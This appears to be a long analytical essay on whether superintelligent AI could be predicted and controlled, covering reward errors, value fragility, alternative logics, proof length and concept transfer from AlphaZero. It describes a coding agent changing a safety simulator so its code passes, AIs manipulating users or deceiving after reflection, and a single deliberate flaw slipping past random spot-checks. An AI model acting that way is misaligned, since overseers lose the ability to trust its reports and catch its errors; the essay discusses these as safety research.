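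They also showed that a common safeguard can fail. Developers who train a language model on a reward often penalise it for moving far from its original behaviour. If the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, the model can behave almost exactly as before but very rarely produce an output that mistakenly receives an enormous reward. Its average reward can then be arbitrarily high with almost no penalty, though its outputs are no more useful than before.

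Strong optimisation could go wrong even when errors have light tails, if the errors are related to true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which light-tailed errors average zero at every level of true value but occur only among mediocre options, where they have twice the spread of the true values. The highest scores therefore go to mediocre options, and the expected true value again falls back to average.

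Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, which score a chatbot's answers, and found that the rewards looked mostly light-tailed. One test on random text was ambiguous, and a search for text with extreme rewards found only small gains. Yet earlier experiments found that optimising hard for such rewards eventually makes answers worse. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and true value are related in practice. They also warn that future rewards could have heavier tails, since heavy tails are common in real quantities such as financial returns. Nobody has measured the tails of the errors a superintelligence would make about what people value, and even a high correlation would not show how heavy those tails are.

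### How bad an average world would be

Falling back to the average option is harmless if that option is like an ordinary day, but terrible if it is a random arrangement of matter. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) bases its analysis on this contrast. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, whereas a superintelligent robot that maximises a random goal rearranges the world to suit that goal. The paper defines an outcome as catastrophic if its value is below a threshold set somewhere between the values of these two outcomes.

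They then proved a lower limit on how much information a goal must contain about what its designer wants if a highly capable agent is to avoid catastrophe. In a simple version, every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and

bits needed ≥ (1/*p*) × D,

where *p* is the chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, and D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. Suppose that one outcome in 1,000 is safe, that the designer wants a safe one at least half the time, and that *p* is one in a billion. D is then about 4, and the goal needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is far less than the text from which a language model learns. Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be prohibitive, because specifying one outcome might take terabytes and the designer might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

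The proof assumes that learning whether one outcome is good tells the agent nothing about any other. Human values do not fit this assumption, since someone who learns that one blackout was bad can infer a lot about the next. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which the agent can generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups. The theorem is therefore strongest for values with no pattern, and it is unclear how much of it holds for values that an AI can learn from examples.

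Their example doesn't depend on that assumption. A power company rewards a coding agent for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them and then changes the simulator so that its code still passes, something an incompetent agent could not have done.

They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under mild conditions, for any limit, however small, on how much information a goal can contain about what the designer wants, some goal within that limit does better than an untrained policy if the agent optimises only weakly. Similarly, in the heavy-tailed column of the table, the same flawed score works well with a thousand options but fails with a million.

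### Whether people would pass the same test

People's values also differ from one another, which led the researcher Katja Grace to ask how complex and fragile value is. If any slight difference were enough to ruin the future, a world shaped by one person's values would be worthless to other people. Grace also observed, as Carlsmith reports, that Yudkowsky's examples, in which an AI lacks a particular value, are rather special kinds of slight difference. She thought the danger would also depend on speed. If an AI gains influence gradually and people can keep modifying it, they need to correct its values faster than its influence grows.

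Carlsmith takes the comparison with people much further in *An even deeper atheism*. The closest thing he knows to a formal argument for fragility is that two sets of values may agree closely over a small range of options but be unrelated over a much larger one. The best world according to one set would then be no better than a random world according to the other. This argument is not specific to AI. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept a life in an experience machine, or the same perfect moment repeated over and over. If they would still accept it after reflection, then by Yudkowsky's standards they are little better than an AI that fills the universe with paperclips.

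He borrows the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco area. Several lines share a stretch of track, so a passenger going a few stops can take any of them. Further on, one line goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, in opposite directions. Most moral theories likewise agree that stealing from the poor is wrong, because people built them to fit the same familiar cases, but they recommend very different worlds when taken to extremes. Even two classical utilitarians with slightly different definitions of happiness might each regard the other's ideal universe as a waste.

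Taken to its conclusion, the argument implies that nobody could trust anyone else with the future, or even their own later self, since reading a book might change their values. Carlsmith doesn't believe this, and thinks a great many people would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. But anyone who agrees with him has to explain why small differences between people are tolerable when small differences between people and AI are not. One possible answer is that people would converge after enough reflection, which Carlsmith calls a strong and so far undefended hypothesis. Another is that some differences do little harm even under strong optimisation, but then some differences between AI and people might be harmless too.

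The second answer seems right to me but incomplete. The recommender example shows how it could be true, since a 10 percent error in two weights did almost no harm, but it doesn't show that an AI's errors would be similarly harmless. People have broadly similar bodies, brains and upbringings, so their values may differ mostly in ways that matter little. An AI's values might differ from ours in ways that matter much more, even if they looked close to ours when written out in English.

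Carlsmith concludes instead that much of the danger comes from giving any one agent complete power. People have never had identical values, and they live together partly because no one can impose their favourite world on everyone else. He doesn't think that having many competing AIs would solve the problem, since people might have nothing to offer the AIs and no way to defend themselves. One reader of his essay objected that if adding powerful agents with different values were always bad for those already here, ordinary population growth would be bad for them too.

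In a later essay, Carlsmith argues that decent people also give some weight to what others want for themselves. He imagines a law-abiding community whose members spend their money on paperclips and stack them in their back gardens. A tolerant neighbour might find this odd but would have no reason to stop them. An AI that was "nice" in this sense might leave people room to live as they choose, even if its own tastes were strange.

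How much this would help depends on how the AI values additional resources. If its returns diminish sharply, for example because its satisfaction grows with the logarithm of its resources, then giving human wishes 1 percent of the weight would lead it to leave people 1 percent of the resources, or a billion stars in a galaxy of 100 billion. If its satisfaction grows in direct proportion to its resources, the same 1 percent weight could leave people with nothing, because the AI would value every star more as paperclips.

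### How exact an AI's values need to be

Carlsmith returned to the subject in a 2026 essay on what he calls "human-like philosophy". He describes much of philosophy as extending familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. For example, someone with clear views about cruelty to people and pets may have to decide whether doctors should be allowed to experiment on pigs. There may be no objectively correct way to extend those views, but people can still care a lot about doing it their way. A superintelligence will face many cases unlike anything in its training, so its developers need it to extend human concepts as people would on reflection. Teaching it to do this may be more like bringing up a child in a culture than like teaching mathematics.

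He separates the ability to do such philosophy from the disposition to do it. A superintelligence would probably have the ability, since it could work out how people would extend their ethics to a new case. It is harder to make sure that it reasons that way when it acts. As Wei Dai has warned, developers have no easy test for this.

Carlsmith argues that alignment doesn't require perfect philosophy, because a concept needs to withstand only the optimisation that the AI will actually apply to it. He is replying to Yudkowsky's claim that people couldn't build a reliable paperclip maximiser even if they tried, because extreme optimisation would drive it towards borderline objects that it counts as paperclips and people don't. An AI that avoids lying while it does its work puts much less strain on its concept of honesty than one that tries to make the universe as honest as possible. But an AI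 that may not tell a particular lie could still look for the nearest misleading statement that its concept allows.

The standard therefore depends on the AI's job. What Carlsmith calls a sovereign AI might need extremely precise values, because it would reflect and improve itself without limit, then optimise the world for whatever values resulted. He would rather build systems that follow instructions, don't seize power, and help people deal with later problems. Such a system could have a slightly inhuman concept of honesty, which he calls "schmonesty", and still be honest in every case that matters. Spizzirri (2026) similarly thinks, in *The Specification Trap*, that fixed statements of values are often adequate for limited tools that people monitor, but become dangerous in autonomous systems that change the world the statements were written for.

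Carlsmith gives further reasons to think that an instruction-following system can be safe without exact values. The worst things an AI might do, such as killing people or secretly copying itself to another computer, are easy to recognise as wrong. When a well-behaved system is unsure about a hard case, it can often ask. Borderline cases may also matter less because they are borderline. For example, someone who values life need not worry much about whether a self-copying pattern in a computer program is alive. Finally, people already often get moral questions wrong, and this has not ended civilisation.

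I think this is a good answer to the claim that an AI's values must be exactly right, but it depends heavily on knowing how much optimisation a system will apply. In the table, the flawed score passes a test with a thousand options but fails with a million, and the first result gives no warning of the second. Developers who rely on Carlsmith's standard would have to check it again with each more capable system. They would also need the system to keep following instructions, and he accepts that reflection could undermine this. For example, an AI initially committed to honesty might decide on reflection that something else matters more, and begin to deceive people.

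Carlsmith makes an important exception for manipulation. Almost any advanced AI that talks to people will be able to influence them, and the line between persuasion and manipulation is hard to draw. A superintelligence would have to draw it in cases that people can't understand. It couldn't safely just ask them, because its way of asking might itself be manipulative. Spizzirri describes how an assistant could manipulate its user while following the letter of a rule that it must get his consent for important actions. It might build such a warm relationship with him that he approves things he would otherwise have refused.

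Searching for the most effective message also exposes small errors in an AI's concept of manipulation. Suppose that an AI drafts a million messages, discards those it considers manipulative, and sends the most effective of the rest. If its concept misses some forms of manipulation, the message it sends may well use one of them. Carlsmith concludes that an AI's understanding of manipulation may have to be very close to the human one.

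For other delicate questions, such as how to govern the settlement of space, he suggests that developers first build AI systems safe enough for work that doesn't demand very human-like values, and then use them to find out how to build systems that meet a higher standard. Developers can't leave the problem of manipulation to the second stage, because the systems helping with that research would already be able to manipulate the researchers.

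## Whether logic could differ between levels of intelligence

People who knew exactly what a superintelligence valued might still fail to foresee its conclusions if it reasoned differently from them. Step 5 of the case is that it might use a different logic, so that nobody could work out its conclusions from its premises. This could mean any of four things:

- The system accepts different rules of inference, so it treats some arguments as valid that people reject, or the reverse.
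- It uses the same rules but starts from stronger axioms, so it can prove more.
- It uses concepts that people cannot grasp.
- Its reasoning is of a familiar kind but too long for anyone to follow.

Only different rules of inference would be a different logic in the strict sense. That is probably also the least likely of the four.

### Minds with other laws of thought

A rule of inference permits a step from some statements to another. Modus ponens, for example, permits the step from "if the valve is open, gas escapes" and "the valve is open" to "gas escapes". In *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893), the German logician Gottlob Frege imagined beings whose laws of thought contradicted ours. He was attacking the view that logic merely describes how people happen to think. On that view, each group's laws would hold for that group, and neither group would be wrong. Frege said the beings would show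 "a hitherto unknown kind of madness", because he thought the laws of logic are true whatever anyone thinks.

Philosophers call such beings logical aliens. Someone who contradicts himself will normally take something back when a friend points it out, but a logical alien would see nothing to take back. By this test, a language model that contradicts itself and then corrects the error when a user notices is careless rather than alien. Whether logical aliens are possible is an old dispute, which the philosopher James Conant traces from Kant and Frege through Wittgenstein to Hilary Putnam. Wittgenstein objected that to draw a limit to thought, we would have to think both sides of it, including the side that can't be thought.

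Putnam gave a well-known argument in 1968 that science could make people change their logic. He claimed that physics had refuted an ordinary logical rule, much as general relativity had refuted Euclid's geometry as a description of space. Under this rule, if A is true and either B or C is true, then either A and B are both true or A and C are. If an electron's vertical spin is certain to be up, anyone who measures its horizontal spin will find either left or right, but no electron has definite vertical and horizontal spins at the same time. In the quantum logic that Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann devised in 1936, "up, and left or right" is true of this electron, while "up and left" and "up and right" are both false, so the rule fails.

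Few physicists accepted Putnam's proposal, and he later gave it up. We can keep the ordinary rule by denying that the horizontal spin is either left or right before anyone measures it. Even if Putnam had been right, two people had already written down the new logic 32 years earlier.

People have written down many others. Intuitionists, for example, reject the rule that every statement is either true or false, unless somebody can show which. This rules out some simple proofs. Suppose we want to show that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. If √2^√2 is rational, it is an example. If it isn't, then (√2^√2)^√2 is an example, because it equals 2. Most mathematicians accept this proof, but an intuitionist objects that it never says which of the two numbers is the example. (Other work has shown that √2^√2 is irrational.)

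Other logics change what follows from a contradiction. In standard logic, every statement follows from one. If P is true, then "P or pigs can fly" is true, and if P is also false, it follows that pigs can fly. Paraconsistent logics block this inference, which is useful when a hospital database lists two birth dates for the same patient, since that error shouldn't imply that every patient is allergic to penicillin.

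JC Beall and Greg Restall defend logical pluralism, the view that more than one logic is correct. They start from the usual definition that an argument is valid if its conclusion is true in every case where its premises are true. They point out that "case" has several reasonable meanings. If a case is a complete and consistent world, the definition gives standard logic. If it is a stage in the construction of a proof, the definition gives intuitionistic logic. On this view, a superintelligence might use an unfamiliar logic without being irrational or mistaken.

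W. V. Quine argued that anyone who tries to change the laws of logic only changes the subject. If an AI sincerely accepted "the door is open and the door is not open", Quine would conclude that its "not" doesn't mean what ours does, and look for a better translation. He had earlier allowed that evidence could lead people to revise even the laws of logic, so his point is that such a revision changes what the logical words mean. Translation has worked before, as when Gödel showed in 1933 how to turn every theorem of standard arithmetic into one that an intuitionist accepts, so each side can follow what the other is doing.

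Donald Davidson went further, arguing that to work out what a speaker means, an interpreter has to assume that most of the speaker's beliefs are true and fit together. Otherwise, nothing the speaker does would favour one translation over another. If people could make no sense at all of a system's outputs, they would have no grounds for saying that it had a rival logic, or even beliefs.

Davidson's argument limits what people could have reason to say about such a mind, but not what the mind could do. A machine that nobody could interpret might still take over a power grid. But it would have to predict how the grid responds and choose its steps accordingly, which would give interpreters plenty of evidence about its reasoning. A planner would achieve little if it knew that cutting a cable stops a pump, and that it had cut the cable, but never concluded that the pump had stopped. Training tends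 to remove failures like this because they reduce the system's reward, but it might leave oddities in reasoning that never affects a result.

If an AI used a rival logic, people who knew its rules could still predict what it would infer, at least as well as they can with standard logic. They could write the rules into a proof checker. The risk is that people assume the wrong rules. Suppose developers discover that a system believes both that it must obey shutdown orders and that it need not. They might expect it to drop one belief once they point out the conflict, but a system with a paraconsistent logic could keep both.

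A more likely source of strangeness is the way a system finds its ideas. In *Must Machines Be Logical?*, a section of *The Society of Mind* (1986), the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky argued that people seldom use logic to get new ideas, but use it afterwards to test them, tidy them up and explain them to others. He also recalled Edgar Allan Poe's argument that a supposed chess-playing machine had to be a fraud because a real machine would be perfectly logical and never lose. Poe confused how a machine's parts work with how the whole behaves. A neural network does exact arithmetic and can still reason badly, or reach a good idea in a way nobody would have thought of. Its users can test the idea by ordinary logic however the network found it.

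### Stronger axioms

Two reasoners with the same rules can differ in what they can prove because one starts from more axioms. The standard axioms for whole numbers, Peano arithmetic, include induction, the principle that if 0 has some property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every whole number has it. These axioms are enough to prove most of what people ordinarily prove about whole numbers, but not a theorem that Reuben Goodstein published in 1944.

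Take the number 4 and write it in powers of 2, including any exponents, as 2^2. Change every 2 to a 3, which gives 3^3 = 27, and subtract 1. Write the result, 26, in powers of 3, change every 3 to a 4, subtract 1 again, and continue in the same way.

| Base | Number | Written in that base | With ω in place of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2^2 | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 2·3^2 + 2·3 + 2 | ω^2·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
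| 4 | 41 | 2·4^2 + 2·4 + 1 | ω^2·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 2·5^2 + 2·5 | ω^2·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 2·6^2 + 6 + 5 | ω^2·2 + ω + 5 |

Goodstein's theorem states that the sequence reaches 0 whatever number it starts from, even though the numbers seem to grow forever. Starting from 3, this takes five steps. Starting from 4, it takes about 7 × 10^121,210,694 steps.

The last column shows why. Ordinals continue the counting order beyond the whole numbers. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after all the whole numbers and is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω·2, ω^2 and ω^ω. Changing the base makes the number much larger but leaves its entry in the last column unchanged, and subtracting 1 makes that entry smaller. A sequence of ordinals that keeps getting smaller must end after finitely many steps, so the numbers must reach 0.

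This proof uses induction over all the ordinals below ε₀, the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. *Goodstein at the Second Threshold* (2026) explains that set theory can prove that this kind of induction works, but Peano arithmetic can't. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that Peano arithmetic can't prove Goodstein's theorem by any other method either. They used advanced methods, but *Goodstein's theorem revisited* (Rathjen, 2014) gives an elementary proof of their result, with tools that Rathjen thinks mathematicians had by the 1940s or 1950s.

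For any particular starting number, a reasoner limited to Peano arithmetic can still prove that the sequence ends, but it has no single proof that covers every starting number. It can also check that the proof in set theory follows the rules, since this only requires comparing finite strings of symbols. It can't conclude that the theorem is true, though, unless it trusts the axioms of set theory.

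How much anyone has to trust an AI's axioms depends on the statement it proves from them. Suppose an AI proves from unfamiliar axioms that a program will never open a certain valve. If that were false, the program would open the valve after some finite number of steps, and a record of those steps would be a proof in ordinary arithmetic that contradicts the AI's. So anyone who believes that the axioms are consistent with each other and with ordinary arithmetic can rely on the conclusion. Goodstein's theorem requires more trust, because a counterexample would be a sequence that never ends, and no finite list of its terms could show that it never ends.

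Even a great logician can adopt inconsistent axioms. One of the axioms in Frege's *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* led to a contradiction, which Bertrand Russell pointed out to him in 1902, nine years after the first volume appeared. People should therefore be careful about accepting an axiom just because a superintelligence finds it obvious.

Stronger axioms would make a superintelligence harder to predict only until people learned what the axioms were. Mathematicians already study axioms far stronger than standard set theory, and could study a new one too. Developers could require a system to state the axioms behind every proof, and reject any proof that used one they hadn't approved. They would lose some true conclusions, but probably few that matter in practice, since engineering seldom depends on what a process does after 10^121,210,694 steps.

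### How stronger axioms shorten proofs

Extra axioms can also greatly shorten the proof of a statement that weaker axioms can already prove. Consider the statement "This statement has no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than a googolplex symbols", where a googolplex is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros. If it had such a proof, Peano arithmetic could also prove that the proof exists, and so would be inconsistent. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the statement is true. Adding that consistency as an axiom therefore allows a proof of about a page. Peano arithmetic can also prove the statement without the extra axiom, by checking that no text with fewer than a googolplex symbols is a proof of it. But since the statement is true, any proof in Peano arithmetic has at least a googolplex symbols, too many to write down with the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

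Gödel announced a general result of this kind in 1936. First-order arithmetic is about numbers, second-order arithmetic is also about sets of numbers, third-order arithmetic adds sets of those sets, and so on. *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021) states the result for theorems that can be proved at two neighbouring levels. No computable function of the number of steps in the higher-level proof limits the number of steps in the shortest lower-level proof. Whatever formula someone proposes, such as squaring the length of the higher-level proof or raising 10 to the power of that length, some theorem's shortest lower-level proof is longer than the formula allows. Gödel never published a proof. Other logicians proved versions that count symbols instead of steps, and *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss, 1994) gave the first publicly known proof of Gödel's own claim.

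Harvey Friedman found examples that are more natural than statements that refer to their own proofs. One, about sequences of branching diagrams, has a short proof in second-order arithmetic, but the length of its shortest proof in Peano arithmetic is at least the value of a tower of a thousand 2s, each the exponent of the one below.

A weaker reasoner may thus be unable in practice to verify something that its own axioms imply. People in this position could still read and understand the short proof, but they would have to decide whether to trust its extra axiom. In a 1956 letter to von Neumann, which Buss quotes, Gödel imagined a machine that could quickly determine whether a statement has a proof of a given length. He wrote that it could completely replace mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions, except for setting up the axioms.

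### Concepts beyond human reach

A superintelligence might also use concepts that humans couldn't grasp, however they were explained. In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn introduced the term "cognitive closure" for this kind of limit. A mind is closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp that property. A monkey can grasp things that a rat can't, and McGinn saw no reason to think that human minds are the first without such limits. He suggested that people are closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness.

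The philosopher Thomas Nagel had used a similar example against Davidson's argument. He imagined people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. They could speak and reason but never understand general relativity. If a philosopher among them argued that nothing exists beyond what they could conceive, he would be wrong, and adults might be making the same mistake.

The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), arguing that people are "universal explainers" who can understand anything that can be understood. His argument relies on the universality of computation, meaning that general-purpose computers differ only in speed and memory. If human thought is universal in a similar way, a superintelligence could differ from people only in speed and memory, and people can increase their own with writing and computers.

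Turing's result supports part of this. A person with a pencil and enough paper can carry out any program, and no rat or monkey can, so the difference between people and other animals may well be a threshold that needs to be crossed only once. But a person can carry out a program without understanding it. Someone who worked through Stockfish's calculations by hand, for example, would play superb chess without knowing why any of the moves was good.

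Doing the computation by hand would also take far too long. A large language model may do about a trillion arithmetic operations for each token it produces, so a person doing one operation a second would need about 32,000 years per token. Universality guarantees that the person would eventually get the right answer, but only with unlimited time and paper.

The same problem affects explanation. People can keep only a handful of items in mind at once, so they understand complicated things by grouping them into concepts and building new concepts from old ones. Suppose an AI has fifty such layers, where the definition of the first concept uses an ordinary term twice and the definition of each later concept uses the previous one twice. Written out in full, a sentence that uses the fiftieth concept would contain 2^50 copies of the ordinary term, which is more than a thousand trillion. Deutsch could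 correctly say that nothing in the sentence is beyond human vocabulary, but nobody will understand it in that form, as McGinn could correctly point out.

People could instead learn the layers one at a time, as students do in mathematics. Whether this works depends on how many layers there are and how long each takes to learn. At a week each, a student could learn fifty in a year, but 50,000 would take about a thousand years. Deutsch may therefore be right that people can in principle understand any concept, even if many would take longer than a human lifetime to learn. We can't work out how many from Turing's theorem, but researchers can test whether people can learn particular concepts from machines.

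### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, became far better at chess than any person by playing against itself, without seeing a human game. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that as the program learned, its network developed internal representations that corresponded to many human chess concepts. This suggests that the game itself leads different learners to some of the same ideas.

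*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looks for concepts in AlphaZero that people don't have. For each position, AlphaZero's network computes long lists of numbers. The researchers searched for patterns in these numbers that were stronger along the line of play AlphaZero chose than along lines it considered and rejected. They treated each such pattern as a possible concept.

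They then applied two filters. The first kept only concepts that an earlier version of the network, which did not yet know them, could learn from examples. The second kept only concepts that fit AlphaZero's games better than they fit grandmasters' games. The first filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidates, and the second removed 27.1 percent of the rest, leaving less than 2 percent.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to learn some of the concepts that remained. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were, and the method doesn't describe them in words.

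| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 percent to 47 percent. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and did worse on 2.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster made the natural move of placing a bishop on a good central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later and gain an advantage. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before studying AlphaZero's solutions and two of four afterwards.

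Schut and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept. The sample was very small, at four people. The players may have improved because the second set of puzzles was easier, or only because the solutions prompted them to look for stranger moves. Since every player received the teaching, the experiment can't separate these explanations. It also doesn't show that people can learn every machine concept, because the first filter kept only those that another network could learn. The discarded candidates don't support McGinn either, since no person tried to learn them.

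The experiment shows that people can understand an idea that looks alien to them. One grandmaster called a plan "not natural" but explained clearly what it was for. The teaching also worked without words, so people might learn to recognise a concept that neither they nor the machine could define. But chess is an unusually favourable case, because the rules are fixed and each puzzle has a solution that AlphaZero can show. A person who studied examples of what "galaxy Joe" values would have no similar way to check whether she had understood.

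If some concepts remained beyond human understanding, people might still predict results they can describe in their own terms, such as a win for AlphaZero. Control would be harder, because people can't write a rule against something they have no concept of. An AI could obey every rule about lying, stealing and violence and still do a kind of harm that nobody had thought of. Developers might partly make up for this by monitoring concepts they don't understand. Schut and colleagues located each pattern in the network before anyone knew what it meant, and a monitor could in principle flag unfamiliar patterns that tend to come before bad results.

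### Reasoning too long to follow

Some reasoning is beyond people only because of its length. In 2016 three computer scientists proved that however the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 are coloured red and blue, some three numbers of the same colour will satisfy a² + b² = c². Every step of the proof is elementary, but the complete file took up 200 terabytes. Reading it at an ordinary speed of about 1,000 characters a minute would take 380,000 years.

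The AI proofs of 2026 are much shorter but already too long to read comfortably. Reading the 13 million lines of the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem at one second per line would take ninety working weeks. But people can understand why a theorem is true even when its computer-checked proof is too long to read. Number theorists had understood why Fermat's Last Theorem is true since the 1990s, and the new proof mainly made them certain of the details. When an AI settles an open question, people may be certain of the answer before anyone understands why it is true.

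In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, objected to this in a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major open problems, but wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, and mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying it until students could follow it in a textbook. The medallists complained that companies often rush to announce AI solutions without a proper write-up or any attempt to isolate the new ideas. The declaration had more than 7,200 signatures within five days, and *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026) connects it to growing alarm among mathematicians.

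Akshay Venkatesh, a fellow Fields medallist, had already raised a related worry. He told Quanta Magazine in *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that mathematicians risk losing the direct experience of understanding. If that happened, fewer people could judge whether a formal statement captures the question they care about.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied to the declaration in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but pointed out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have never fully understood. No individual can absorb the whole classification of finite simple groups, for example. He wrote that expertise "is not exhaustive; it is selective". He expects that interpreting what an AI produces may take many mathematicians working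 together, as it sometimes does with human work.

In the other response, the mathematician M. Levent Doğan agreed with the medallists about understanding but thought they should have criticised their own institutions, which have long rewarded people for the number of papers they publish. He also questioned the contrast between proving and understanding, since an AI that gets very good at finding proofs may also get good at explaining them. The gap the medallists describe would then be temporary.

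Neither the medallists nor their critics suggested that AI uses a different logic. They disagree about time, effort and what people choose to value. Every step in the computer-checked proofs is guaranteed to follow rules that people wrote. This is weaker evidence about AI reasoning in general than it might seem, because the checker would have rejected a proof in any other logic.

Some truths may never have an explanation short enough for a human to understand. Buss notes that some short true sentences have only extremely long proofs in a given system. A new concept or axiom can sometimes shorten these proofs, but nothing guarantees that one always will. Where none does, a superintelligence, like everyone else, would have only a long calculation and no deeper reason to report.

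If length were the only thing that kept people from following a superintelligence's reasoning, they could not predict its conclusions by thinking them through, but they could still control how it used those conclusions. They could require a machine-checked proof for any question that can be stated formally. For an ordinary plan, they could ask for the reasoning in small steps and check some of them at random. If 5 percent of the steps are bad, checking 100 at random will find at least one bad step more than 99 percent of the time. But if a plan of 10,000 steps contains a single deliberate flaw, the same check will find it only 1 percent of the time. To catch it reliably, people would need a checker that examines every step, or a second system with a reason to point out the flaw.
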